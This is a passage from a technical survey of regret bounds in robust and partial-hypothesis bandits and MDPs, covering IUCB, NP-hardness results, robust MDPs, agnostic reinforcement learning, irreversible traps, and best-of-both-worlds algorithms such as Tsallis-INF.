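Fixed blocks waste rounds on bad arms. In the example, the single block at $x=-1$ earned −0.45 per round, 0.65 below the maximin value. With blocks of 10,000 rounds, that block would lose 6,500 in total reward relative to the maximin value.

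The improved learner ends a block as soon as it has learned enough, but it then needs a way to score outcomes outside the ellipsoid. Let $p(x,y) = w^{T}V^{-1}w$ for $w=(1,x,y)$, which is large when the outcome is unfamiliar. The learner plays the arm that maximizes

$$U(x) = \min_{y\in D}\bigl[\,r(x,y) + \lambda\,p(x,y)\,\bigr].$$

The penalty $\lambda p$ replaces the sharp boundary of the ellipsoid. It makes unfamiliar outcomes look better than they are, so arms the learner knows little about get high scores.

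Kosoy and Pathak first show that, with high probability, $r(x,y) \ge v_{h^*}(x) - c\sqrt{p(x,y)}$ for every arm and outcome, where $c$ grows only logarithmically with $T$. Completing the square gives $c\sqrt p \le \lambda p + c^2/4\lambda$. So the score of every arm is at least its true value minus $c^2/4\lambda$, and the highest score is at least $V_{h^*} - c^2/4\lambda$. The score of the chosen arm is also at most $r(x,\bar y) + \lambda p(x,\bar y)$, whatever the average outcome $\bar y$ turns out to be. After $n$ rounds of a block, these two facts together bound the block's regret:

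$$n\,\bigl(V_{h^*} - r(x,\bar y)\bigr) \le \lambda\, n\,p(x,\bar y) + \frac{c^2 n}{4\lambda}.$$

The learner can compute $n\,p(x,\bar y)$ after every round. When this value reaches 1, the learner ends the block and adds $n\,\bar w\bar w^{T}$ to $V$. The last observation can raise the value to at most 4, so the first term contributes at most $4\lambda$ per block. Each completed block at least doubles the determinant of $V$, as before, so there are about $\log T$ blocks. The second term totals $c^2T/4\lambda$ over the whole game. With $\lambda = \sqrt T$, both totals are of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

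In the million-round example, $\lambda$ is 1,000. The learner's first visit to $x=-1$ lasts one round, and each later visit lasts about twice as long as the one before. The learner stops choosing the arm after roughly 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000.

GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes. No learner can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors, because the setting includes ordinary stochastic linear bandits, for which $\sqrt T$ is a known lower bound.

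The constants leave more room for improvement. In the disk example, the proved bound falls below one unit of reward per round only after about two trillion rounds. Knowing $S$ would let the designer choose a larger $\lambda$ and reduce this to fewer than two billion. The example suggests that the learner may do far better than its bound, but Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments.

### Where computation becomes hard

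To choose an arm, the learner has to maximize a score that is a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum over an auxiliary vector, which leaves a single maximization. This problem is not concave, but it has only six quadratic constraints however many dimensions the balls have, and a theorem of Daniel Bienstock gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of such constraints. The algorithm's approximation error adds at most 1 to the total regret.

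Small changes to the setting destroy this:

| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints | Polynomial-time learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Yes, with the adversarial bandit algorithm Exp3 |
| Polytope | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Trilinear | NP-hard |

A simplex of arms is easy to handle because playing an interior point is never better than randomizing over the corners, so the learner can treat the corners as a finite list of arms.

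All three hardness proofs begin with planning, which means finding the best arm when the hypothesis is known. An efficient learning algorithm could also be used to plan efficiently, by running it against a simulated worst-case adversary and returning the arm from a randomly chosen round. On average, that arm's value is only about $R_T/T$ below the maximum. So if planning is NP-hard, learning with regret of order $T^{1-\alpha}$, for some fixed $\alpha>0$, is hard too.

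When the arms form a polytope, finding the best arm can be NP-hard, because the problem can encode MAX-CUT. Given a graph, let each arm assign a number between −1 and 1 to every vertex. For each edge, the hypothesis fixes one outcome coordinate at a small multiple of the difference between the numbers at the edge's two ends. It leaves one further coordinate, the reward, free. Since the outcome must stay inside the unit ball, larger differences along the edges limit how far the adversary can lower the reward. The best arm therefore assigns −1 to one end and 1 to the other for as many edges as possible, which solves MAX-CUT.

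Trilinear constraints let the coefficients on the outcome vary with the arm. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, each arm has exactly one possible mean outcome, which is the same under every hypothesis, so the adversary has no choice and there is nothing to learn. Yet finding the best arm would reveal the size of the largest clique in a graph, meaning the largest group of vertices that are all connected to one another. The general framework behind IUCB allows such constraints, so a good regret bound there does not imply that an efficient learner exists.

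Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. Suppose each arm and each hypothesis corresponds to a group of 20 vertices out of 200. In each round the learner sees a graph on these vertices, and its reward is the share of pairs within its chosen group that are connected. The hypothesis for a group $U$ is only that all the pairs in $U$ are always connected. A planner that knows $U$ picks it and earns 1 every round. But the adversary can show the same graph each time, and a learner that doesn't know $U$ must find a clique of 20 vertices among about $10^{27}$ groups. Any group that isn't a clique earns at least $1/190$ less per round.

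The learner sees the whole graph after the first round, so the obstacle here is computation, not information. With unlimited computing power, it could keep a list of the pairs that have always been connected and pick any clique of 20 on that list. Every loss would permanently remove pairs from the list, so its total regret could not exceed $19{,}900/190 \approx 105$. A polynomial-time learner cannot do this in general unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomized algorithms. Kosoy and Pathak leave open whether some natural set of oracles, in addition to a planner, would always make efficient learning possible.

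## Partial hypotheses in environments with states

In a robust bandit, the learner has the same arms to choose from in every round, though the adversary may remember what the learner did. In most reinforcement learning problems, an action also changes the state in which the agent takes its next action. A partial hypothesis then has to describe how states follow one another, and the agent has to plan several steps ahead against whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified.

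### Leaving a transition open

The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action.

A partial MDP replaces each transition distribution with a credal set $M(s,a)$. If the set has one member, the transition distribution is fixed. Otherwise the adversary picks a member each time the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, as in a robust bandit. Most of the literature calls this a robust MDP. Appel and Kosoy note that it is equivalent to a zero-sum game with states, in which one player picks the actions and the other picks the distributions.

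With $n$ steps left, the most that the agent can guarantee from state $s$ is

$$V_n(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in M(s,a)} \Bigl[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V_{n-1}(s') \Bigr], \qquad V_0 = 0 .$$

Backward induction computes $V_1$ for every state, then $V_2$, and so on.

### A four-day fishing trip

Suppose a boat has four days to fish and starts in the harbor. Each day in the harbor, the skipper can fish near the shore for a catch of 10 or sail out. Sailing out takes all day, with no catch, and the current carries the boat to either a reef or a sandbank. At the reef, the boat catches 25 in a day and is back in the harbor by the next morning. At the sandbank, it catches 16 a day and stays there until the trip ends. The skipper knows all this but does not know what governs the current, so the adversary chooses between the reef and the sandbank.

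| Days left | Guaranteed catch from harbor | Best action in harbor | From reef | From bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | fish near shore | 25 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | fish near shore | 35 | 32 |
| 3 | 32 | sail out | 45 | 48 |
| 4 | 45 | sail out | 57 | 64 |

With three days left, for instance, fishing near the shore guarantees $10 + 20 = 30$. Sailing out is better because it guarantees 32, which is what the boat earns if it ends up at the bank, the worse destination. It would earn 35 at the reef. With four days left, the reef is the worse destination, because the boat then has time to settle at the bank and earn 48.

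The maximin policy is therefore to sail out at once and, if the boat lands at the reef, to spend the last two days near the shore. This guarantees a total of 45. A skipper who has only ever drifted to the reef and trusts that record instead sails out again with two days left, hoping for a total of 50. If the current carries the boat to the bank this time, the total is only 41.

Backward induction works here because the adversary can make a new choice on every crossing. If the hypothesis instead required the current to lead to the same place for the whole trip, the first crossing would reveal where the second one leads. After landing at the reef, the skipper could safely sail out again and make 50, and landing at the bank would still yield 48. The guarantee would rise from 45 to 48, but the best action in the harbor would depend on the past as well as the present state.

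### Kosoy's proposal of 2018

Kosoy's research agenda of 2018 proposed to carry incomplete models over from forecasting to reinforcement learning. A hypothesis $\Phi$ becomes a nonempty convex set of environments, and a policy's value under $\Phi$ is its worst expected utility over the set. Let $U_\gamma$ be total utility when each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma < 1$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies $\pi^*_\gamma$, chosen without knowing which hypothesis is true, satisfies

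$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1}\Bigl(\max_\pi \min_{\mu \in \Phi} E_{\mu,\pi}[U_\gamma] - \min_{\mu \in \Phi} E_{\mu,\pi^*_\gamma}[U_\gamma]\Bigr) = 0$$

for every $\Phi$ in the class. As the agent becomes more patient, its early losses while learning matter less and less.

The agenda also gave a reason to think that small models could describe a large world. A finite partial MDP can be true of physical reality even though physical reality is not a finite MDP. The designer divides the real states into cells and lets the adversary choose the exact state within the cell after each transition.

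How well this works depends on the size of the cells. Suppose a robot in a corridor moves forward 0.6 meters at a time. If the cells are one meter long, a robot at the start of a cell is still in that cell after one move. The adversary can put it back at the start, so the model does not guarantee that the robot ever leaves the cell. If the cells are 0.5 meters long, every move takes the robot at least one cell forward, so the model guarantees 0.5 of the 0.6 meters the robot actually moves.

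Kosoy suggested a further generalization in which an environment $\mu$ can belong to a hypothesis to a degree $\phi(\mu)$ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then the minimum over all environments of

$$E_{\mu,\pi}[U] + 1 - \phi(\mu).$$

If $\phi(\mu)$ is the expected utility of a fixed policy $\pi_0$, this value is 1 minus the largest shortfall of $\pi$ against $\pi_0$ in any environment. Learning that hypothesis means learning to do as well as $\pi_0$ in every environment, which is the aim of expert advice. The agenda left regret bounds for partial MDPs to later work.

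### Tracking the cards without predicting the dealer

The agent often cannot see the state. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (Talvitie and Singh, 2014) uses the example of Three Card Monte. A dealer shows the player an ace, turns three cards face down, and swaps two of them at a time. The player must then point to the ace.

A model that assigns probabilities to everything the player might see has to predict the dealer's swaps. After ten swaps there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences, and a human dealer may choose among them by some complicated habit. But the player only needs to know where the ace is now, so a model with three states, one for each position, is enough. For example, if the ace starts in position 2 and the dealer swaps cards 1 and 2 and then cards 2 and 3, the ace is in position 1.

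Talvitie and Singh call this a *prediction profile model*. Its states are labeled with predictions for a short list of questions, such as "if I turn over card 1, will it be the ace?", and the dealer's swaps move it from state to state. They consider a model successful if it answers those questions accurately and its answers lead to good decisions. In experiments, they learned such models for some systems too complex for standard methods, which predict everything.

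As a partial hypothesis, the three-state model specifies where the ace goes after each swap but not which swaps occur. Talvitie and Singh assume that someone has already chosen the questions. Their work supports the claim that partial models can be much simpler than complete ones, but it has no adversary or regret bound, so it does not show what a learner can guarantee.

### When only the rewards are adversarial

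Regret guarantees came earlier for problems in which the adversary controls the rewards but not the transitions. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) gives the example of a store manager who knows how customer demand varies but not how prices and storage costs will change. The learner knows every transition probability, and after each step it sees the whole reward function for that step. Its benchmark is the best stationary policy in hindsight. A stationary policy's action depends only on the current state.

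Running Hedge with every such policy as an expert would require about $10^{15}$ experts for 50 states and two actions, and the regret bound would grow with the number of states. Even-Dar and colleagues instead run a separate expert algorithm in each state, with the actions as its experts. An action's payoff includes its effect on later rewards, assuming that the learner keeps its current policy. The overall regret is then roughly an average of the regrets in the individual states, weighted by how often the benchmark policy visits them. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the bound does not depend on the number of states. It depends on the logarithm of the number of actions and on the *mixing time*, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering.

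This is possible because the transitions are fixed. The learner knows where any other policy would have taken it, and it has seen the rewards there. By contrast, the skipper who fished near the shore on a given day cannot know where the current would have taken the boat if it had gone elsewhere.

### A lock that hides its own progress

When the adversary also controls the transitions, competing with the best policy in hindsight can become infeasible. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* for games in which the learner sees states and rewards but not its opponent's actions.

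The construction is a kind of combination lock. An episode has $H$ steps. At each step the agent is in one of two rooms, labeled 0 and 1, and goes through one of two doors. A secret code of $H$ bits, the same in every episode, determines which door is right in each room. The agent gets a high reward at the end only if it takes the right door at every step.

Normally, an agent could learn the code bit by bit by noticing which rooms its choices led to. The adversary prevents this by tossing a coin at every step to decide which of the next two rooms is on the right path. The agent's next room is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether its last choice was right or wrong. The agent can learn only from the final reward, which shows only whether the entire code was right. With 30 steps, over a billion codes are possible. A learner that tries a million of them has less than a one in a thousand chance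 of finding the right one, while a policy that follows the right code succeeds in every episode.

Over $T$ episodes, Tian and colleagues show that every learner's worst-case regret is at least of order

$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H\,T},\; T\}.$$

The minimax value avoids the problem because it allows for an opponent that draws a new code at random in every episode. Such an opponent would limit any agent to a success rate of $2^{-30}$. The minimax value is therefore close to the value of never opening the lock, so a learner that never opens it has almost no regret.

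This only partly justifies the weaker benchmark. It shows that no learner could meet the stronger one in general, but the agent still misses a reward that was available in every episode. Partial hypotheses do not solve this problem. A designer could add a hypothesis for each possible code, and the true one would have a high maximin value. But the lower bound would then apply to robust regret too, so the learner would again need about a billion episodes.

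Seeing the opponent's moves does not always make learning tractable. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) gives a game with two states and two actions per player, played against a fixed opponent whose policy uses the history. Learning the best reply in this game is computationally hard, assuming that no efficient algorithm can recover a hidden parity rule from noisy examples. If the opponent's policy depends only on the current state and step, finding the best reply is an ordinary MDP problem. But *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that when the opponent switches among a few such policies, it is statistically intractable to compete with the best fixed policy of that kind.

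| Adversary controls | Learner sees | Benchmark | Result over $T$ episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Its own rewards and states | Best policy in hindsight | Regret of order $\sqrt T$ |
| Rewards and transitions | Its own rewards and states | Best policy in hindsight | Regret exponential in $H$, or linear in $T$ |
| Rewards and transitions | Opponent's actions as well | Best Markov policy in hindsight | Intractable |
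| Rewards and transitions | Opponent's whole policy after each episode | Best policy in a given class | Order $\sqrt T$ if the class or the opponent's set of policies is small enough |
| Rewards and transitions | Its own rewards and states | Minimax value | Sublinear regret |

### Learning to earn the maximin value

Tian and colleagues reach the minimax value with an algorithm that never estimates the transitions. It can't estimate them because the next state depends on the opponents' actions, which it does not see. The algorithm keeps exponential weights over actions for each state and step, and scores an action by the reward received plus an estimate of the next state's value. The estimates start high and include a bonus for rarely visited states, which keeps the learner exploring. The regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ and does not depend on how many actions the opponents have. By comparison,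 modeling five opponents with ten actions each would mean covering 100,000 joint actions.

Appel and Kosoy improve the rate to $\sqrt T$. They treat a whole episode as one round of a robust bandit, where an arm is a policy for the episode and the outcome is everything that happens in it. Such a bandit can have an enormous number of arms, since ten states, ten steps and two actions already give about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies. The learner knows the states, the actions and the length of an episode, but it has to learn the credal sets of next states and rewards from experience. In most work on robust MDPs, by contrast, the agent trains in a simulator and the sets are balls around the simulator's predictions.

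For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, they prove a robust regret of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. They assume that at least one behavior allowed by the true hypothesis keeps the expected reward from any point to the end of the episode at 1 or less, whatever the agent does.

On the same scale, the bound of Tian and colleagues is about $H\,(SA)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the newer bound is smaller only when $T$ exceeds $S^7 A$. With two actions, this threshold is about 4,400 episodes for three states and about 2.6 billion for twenty. The better rate is therefore mainly of theoretical interest unless there are very few states.

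Part of the method is to replace each true hypothesis with a much weaker one. For each state and step, the weaker hypothesis consists of one recommended action and a single inequality about it, with no constraints on the other actions. In the harbor with four days left, the recommended action could be sailing out, and the inequality could be that the expected value of the next state is at least 45, where the reef counts as 45 and the bank as 48. This omits the catch near the shore and nearly everything about the current, but it is enough to guarantee 45. The learner can concentrate on these weaker hypotheses because low regret against them implies low regret against the originals.

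Planning with a known hypothesis is easy because backward induction takes little computation, but learning is harder. Appel and Kosoy's method is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve $\sqrt T$ regret. Such an algorithm exists for learners that can see the adversary's actions, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural when the adversary only represents what the hypothesis doesn't specify. The efficient learner in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* does not settle the question because its setting has no states.

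*Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013) solves a narrower problem, in which some transitions follow fixed probabilities, others are arbitrary, and the learner isn't told which are which. The algorithm adapts to the adversarial behavior it meets, and its regret against the minimax policy is similar to that of a learner in a purely stochastic MDP. The skipper could begin by assuming that the current has fixed odds and become cautious only if the record doesn't fit this assumption. An adversary could escape notice by imitating fixed odds, but then planning for those odds would do no harm. Appel and Kosoy describe the setting as a very narrow special case of theirs, because each transition is either a single distribution or a set that the learner knows in advance.

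### Competing with a class of policies

Agnostic reinforcement learning keeps the best policy as its benchmark and instead restricts the adversary, which may choose any MDP but must use the same one in every episode. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) ask how many episodes a learner needs to find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in a given class $\Pi$. The class need not contain an optimal policy, and the learner has no model of the environment.

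For some classes the answer is at least of order

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\; |\Pi|,\; SA\}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The learner can nearly achieve each of the three terms with a simple method. Trying every policy in the class gives $|\Pi|$, and learning the whole MDP gives $SA$. For $A^H$, the learner chooses all its actions at random and judges each policy by the episodes in which those actions are the ones the policy would have chosen. With two actions and 20 steps, this happens in about one episode in a million for any given policy.

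Some large classes are much easier. Suppose each policy takes action 1 in one particular state and action 0 everywhere else. A run of 20 steps then contains at most one action 1, so there are only 21 possible action sequences, however many states there are. Jia and colleagues generalize this count with the *spanning capacity* of a class, which is the largest number of state–action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step of a deterministic MDP. The spanning capacity in this example is 21.

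If the learner has a simulator that can restart from any state, the spanning capacity determines how much data it needs, up to factors of $H$ and $\log|\Pi|$. Without the simulator, some policy classes with small spanning capacity need more episodes than any polynomial in that capacity. Learning without the simulator is feasible if the spanning capacity is small and a small set of core policies can imitate every policy in the class except on paths that pass through a few states.

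A simple environment may not help either. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) constructs environments in which a fixed set of starting distributions would cover everything the policies can reach, but a learner that has to find this coverage itself needs exponentially many samples, even with a simulator. Li's positive result assumes that the learner can restart from states it has already seen and is also given a supply of well-spread starting states. It applies when a small number of hidden states generate the agent's observations and each observation can come from only one of them, as when a robot's camera images come from a few distinguishable rooms.

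Another way to handle wrong models is to tolerate small errors and add a term to the regret that grows with them. Appel and Kosoy object that this usually requires the model to be nearly right in every state, whereas realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions. A partial hypothesis can leave the environment's behavior elsewhere unspecified. This approach gives up the comparison with the best policy, but it does not require the environment to behave the same way in every episode.

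### Mistakes that cannot be undone

All these guarantees depend on the learner's ability to recover from its mistakes. Suppose one of two buttons leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent can press only once. If the agent presses the left button with probability $p$, its expected regret over $T$ rounds is $(1-p)T$ if the left button is the good one and $pT$ if it is the bad one. One of these is at least $T/2$, so no learner can have sublinear regret in both environments. This holds even without an adversary, because the agent can learn which button is good only after its one press. Kosoy calls such irreversible situations *traps*, and they rule out any sublinear regret bound for the class of all computable environments.

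A partial hypothesis that contains both environments has a maximin value of $T/2$. The agent can guarantee this value in expectation by tossing a coin, and it then has no robust regret, even if it ends up with nothing.

The theorems rely on assumptions that rule out traps. Appel and Kosoy divide time into episodes, as do Tian and colleagues. The boat starts each episode back in the harbor, so a mistake can ruin at most one episode. Even-Dar and colleagues assume that the effects of past actions fade at a known rate. *Learning in Online MDPs* (2021) weakens that assumption and proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ for MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

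The adversary can remember earlier episodes, but this is harmless under the maximin benchmark. It can respond to something the agent did on the first trip by choosing the worst current on every later trip. The agent can still guarantee 45 per trip, because that figure already allows for the worst current. Under policy regret, however, the same response could add a fixed amount of regret on every later trip.

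Kosoy's 2018 agenda proposed giving an agent that lives only once a human advisor who knows how to avoid traps. The agent sometimes hands control to the advisor and learns from the advisor's choices which actions are safe. Kosoy acknowledged that this shifts part of the problem to the advisor, who must have learned about the traps somehow. The advisor may also misjudge situations that only the agent could have brought about, such as a half-built reactor that the advisor does not understand.

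## Algorithms for environments that may be stochastic or adversarial

A learner that guards against an adversary may perform worse than necessary when there is no adversary. In an ordinary bandit, the best algorithms for random rewards have regret that grows like $\log T$, whereas against an adversary no algorithm can do better than $\sqrt T$. *Best-of-both-worlds* algorithms achieve both rates without being told which case applies. Their benchmark is the best single arm in hindsight, and they need no hypothesis about which features of the environment are regular.

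### Two algorithms with opposite weaknesses

Suppose there are $K$ arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only the reward of the arm it plays. In the stochastic case, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. The gap $\Delta_i$ is the best arm's mean reward minus that of arm $i$.

UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", is the model for Kosoy's IUCB. It tracks each arm's average reward $\hat\mu_i$ and the number of times $n_i$ it has played the arm. In the version that Kosoy describes, rescaled to rewards between 0 and 1, it plays the arm with the highest value of

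$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n_i}} .$$

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. With high probability, every average is within its bonus of the true mean, so the learner plays a worse arm only while twice that arm's bonus exceeds its gap. This stops after about $4\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ plays. Each play adds $\Delta_i$ to the regret, so the arm adds at most about $4\ln T/\Delta_i$ in total. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 5,500 plays and a regret of 550.

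UCB follows a fixed rule, so an adversary can predict its choices. With two arms, the adversary can always give a reward of 0 to the arm UCB is about to play and 1 to the other. Over $T$ rounds, UCB then earns nothing, while the better arm in hindsight earns at least $T/2$.

Exp3 adapts Hedge to bandits. It draws arm $i$ with probability $w_i$ and observes the arm's loss $\ell$, which is 1 minus the reward. It records an estimated loss of $\ell/w_i$ for that arm and 0 for the others. These estimates are correct on average because $w_i \times \ell/w_i = \ell$, and Exp3 runs Hedge on their totals. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ against any adversary. But the original version also picks an arm uniformly at random on a fraction of rounds of order $1/\sqrt T$, so its regret is of order $\sqrt T$ even when one arm is clearly the best.

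### Detecting an adversary

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether one algorithm could match UCB on random rewards and Exp3 on adversarial ones, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm, SAO, starts by assuming that the rewards are random. With two arms, a simplified version works as follows:

1. Choose arms by tossing a fair coin until one arm's estimated average is clearly higher. Let $\tau$ be the number of rounds this takes.
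2. From then on, play the apparent winner, but in round $t$ try the other arm with probability $\tau/2t$.
3. After each of these later rounds, check that the data still look random. If a check fails, switch permanently to a version of Exp3.

One check is that the winner's lead stays between one third and five thirds of the margin that ended the first phase. Another compares each arm's average reward on the rounds when the learner played it with an Exp3-style estimate of its average over all rounds. Random rewards pass these checks with high probability. An adversary can pass them too, but only by keeping the winner ahead and giving the learner an average reward close to that arm's overall average, so it cannot do much harm.

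The checks are difficult to run because the learner can play the losing arm only rarely. If the first phase takes 10,000 of a million rounds, the learner plays the losing arm about 23,000 times in the remaining rounds. For $K$ arms with smallest gap $\Delta$, the regret is at most of order $\frac{K}{\Delta}(\ln T)^2\ln K$ on random rewards and $\sqrt{KT}\,(\ln T)^{3/2}\ln K$ on adversarial ones. Bubeck and Slivkins regarded SAO as a proof of concept, not a practical algorithm.

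Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, refined the tests and reached the optimal rate for random rewards, with an extra logarithmic factor against adversaries. They also proved that no algorithm with the optimal stochastic rate can have the optimal expected regret against an adversary that reacts to its moves. The results below therefore concern *pseudo-regret*, which compares the learner with the arm that has the lowest expected total loss rather than the arm that turns out to do best.

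### Tsallis-INF

Seldin and Slivkins took the opposite route in 2014, starting from Exp3 and adding exploration to improve its performance on random rewards. This line of work led to Tsallis-INF, which runs no tests and never switches modes. Zimmert and Seldin (2018) proved that it has the optimal rate for both random and adversarial rewards, up to constant factors.

Like Exp3, it keeps an estimated total loss $\hat L_i$ for each arm. In round $t$ it chooses the probabilities $w$ that minimize

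$$\sum_i w_i \hat L_i - \frac{4}{\eta_t}\sum_i \sqrt{w_i}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{2}{\sqrt t}.$$

The first sum favors arms with low losses. The second, a form of Tsallis entropy, keeps the learner from concentrating on one arm too soon. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w_i = \frac{4}{\eta_t^2\,(\hat L_i - x)^2},$$

where $x$ is the number below all the $\hat L_i$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. A few steps of Newton's method are enough to find it.

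These weights fall much more slowly than those of Hedge. Suppose two arms have a gap of 0.2 and the estimated losses are accurate. Tsallis-INF then plays the worse arm with probability about 0.11 after 100 rounds, 0.0023 after 10,000 and 0.000025 after a million. With a learning rate of $1/\sqrt t$, Hedge would reach one in 500 million after 10,000 rounds, far too low for the learner to detect a mistake. When the Tsallis-INF weight is small, it is close to $1/(\Delta_i^2 t)$, so the arm adds about $1/(\Delta_i t)$ to the regret per round, or about $\ln T/\Delta_i$ in total.

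Zimmert and Seldin prove that the pseudo-regret is always at most $4\sqrt{KT}+1$. If the rewards are random and arm $i^*$ is the only best arm, it is also at most

$$\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{4\ln T+12}{\Delta_i} + 4\ln T + \frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}} + \sqrt K + 8 ,$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. With two arms, a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the two bounds are 5,658 and 406. A less noisy way of estimating losses reduces the leading term to $\ln T/\Delta_i$, within a factor of two of the best possible when the gaps are small and the mean losses are near one half.

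### The self-bounding argument

The logarithmic bound comes from the same analysis as the $\sqrt T$ bound. Jin and Luo (2020), in *Simultaneously Learning Stochastic and Adversarial Episodic MDPs with Known Transition*, give a short version. Let $w_{t,i}$ be the expected probability of arm $i$ in round $t$. For some constant $B$, the adversarial analysis shows that

$$R_T \le B\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i\ne i^*}\sqrt{\frac{w_{t,i}}{t}} .$$

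The square roots of $K$ probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt K$, so this is at most $2B\sqrt{KT}$, whatever the adversary does.

If the rewards are random, there is also an exact formula for the regret, because every play of arm $i$ costs $\Delta_i$ on average:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i\ne i^*}\Delta_i\, w_{t,i} .$$

Now write $R_T$ as $2R_T - R_T$, and use the inequality for the first term and the formula for the second:

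$$R_T \le \sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i\ne i^*}\left(2B\sqrt{\frac{w_{t,i}}{t}} - \Delta_i\,w_{t,i}\right) \le \sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{B^2}{\Delta_i\,t} \le B^2\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{1+\ln T}{\Delta_i} .$$

The middle step holds because $2a\sqrt w - bw$ is never more than $a^2/b$.

The regret can be of order $\sqrt T$ only if bad arms keep a lot of weight. On random rewards, that much weight would cause more regret than the first inequality allows. For example, if the worse of two arms with a gap of 0.2 always kept half the weight, the regret would be $0.1\,T$, which eventually exceeds any constant multiple of $\sqrt T$.

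The sums leave out only one arm, so the proof requires a unique best arm. Zimmert and Seldin conjectured that this condition is unnecessary, and in their experiments extra copies of the best arm reduced the regret.

### Between random and adversarial rewards

The exact formula requires the gaps between the arms' mean losses to stay constant, but the mean losses may rise and fall together. Zimmert and Seldin tested this case by alternating between two kinds of phase. In the first, the mean loss was 0 for the best arm and $\Delta$ for the others, and in the second, these rose to $1-\Delta$ and 1. Each phase was 1.6 times as long as the one before. Over ten million rounds, UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF was nearly unaffected.

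UCB fails because it compares average losses from different phases. During a phase of high losses, it mostly plays the best arm, so that arm's average loss rises. A worse arm played mainly in the earlier phase of low losses still has a low average, so UCB switches to it. Tsallis-INF estimates what each arm would have lost if played in every round, so a change of phase affects every arm's estimate equally.

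Average rewards can change while the gaps between them stay fixed in dueling bandits, where the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. Suppose option $i$ beats option $j$ with probability $(1+u_i-u_j)/2$, where $u_i$ is the quality of option $i$. Two copies of Tsallis-INF can each pick one of the two options. A stronger opponent lowers every option's chance of winning by the same amount, so the gaps stay the same and both copies have logarithmic regret.

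An adversary can also corrupt rewards that are otherwise random. Let $C$ be the total corruption, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any arm's loss. An adversary with $C = 10{,}000$ could rewrite 10,000 rounds completely, or shift a million losses by 0.01 each. The exact formula then becomes an inequality,

$$R_T \ge \sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i\ne i^*}\Delta_i\,w_{t,i} - 2C .$$

In the self-bounding argument, one now adds a multiple $\lambda$ of the regret and subtracts the same multiple of this lower bound. With $U = B^2\sum_{i\ne i^*}(1+\ln T)/\Delta_i$ and $\lambda \le 1$, the result is

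$$R_T \le \frac{U}{\lambda} + 2\lambda C .$$

The best $\lambda$ makes this bound of order $U + \sqrt{UC}$. For two arms with a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, $U$ is about 69, ignoring constants. The bound is 69 with no corruption, 152 for $C = 100$ and 900 for $C = 10{,}000$. When $C$ exceeds about 26,000, the adversarial bound of $\sqrt{KT} \approx 1{,}414$ is lower. An earlier bound by Gupta and colleagues grew like $KC$, which is 20,000 for $C = 10{,}000$.

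These bounds compare the learner with the best arm on the corrupted losses. If an adversary keeps corrupting a fixed share of the rounds, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the regret bound is again of order $\sqrt T$.

### Markov decision processes

Jin and Luo extended the method to MDPs with episodes of $L$ steps. When the transitions are fixed and known, each policy has an *occupancy measure* $q(s,a)$, the probability that an episode passes through state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. The expected loss of an episode is $\sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,\ell(s,a)$. The learner can therefore choose an occupancy measure much as Tsallis-INF chooses probabilities, and then follow the corresponding policy.

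The self-bounding argument now has to leave out the best action in every state, but a direct extension of the earlier proof leaves out only one state-action pair per step. Jin and Luo solved this problem by adding another term to the entropy. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{LSAT}$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, against the best fixed policy. If the losses are random with corruption $C$, the regret is also at most of order $U+\sqrt{UC}$, where $U$ is now a different quantity that grows like $\log T$.

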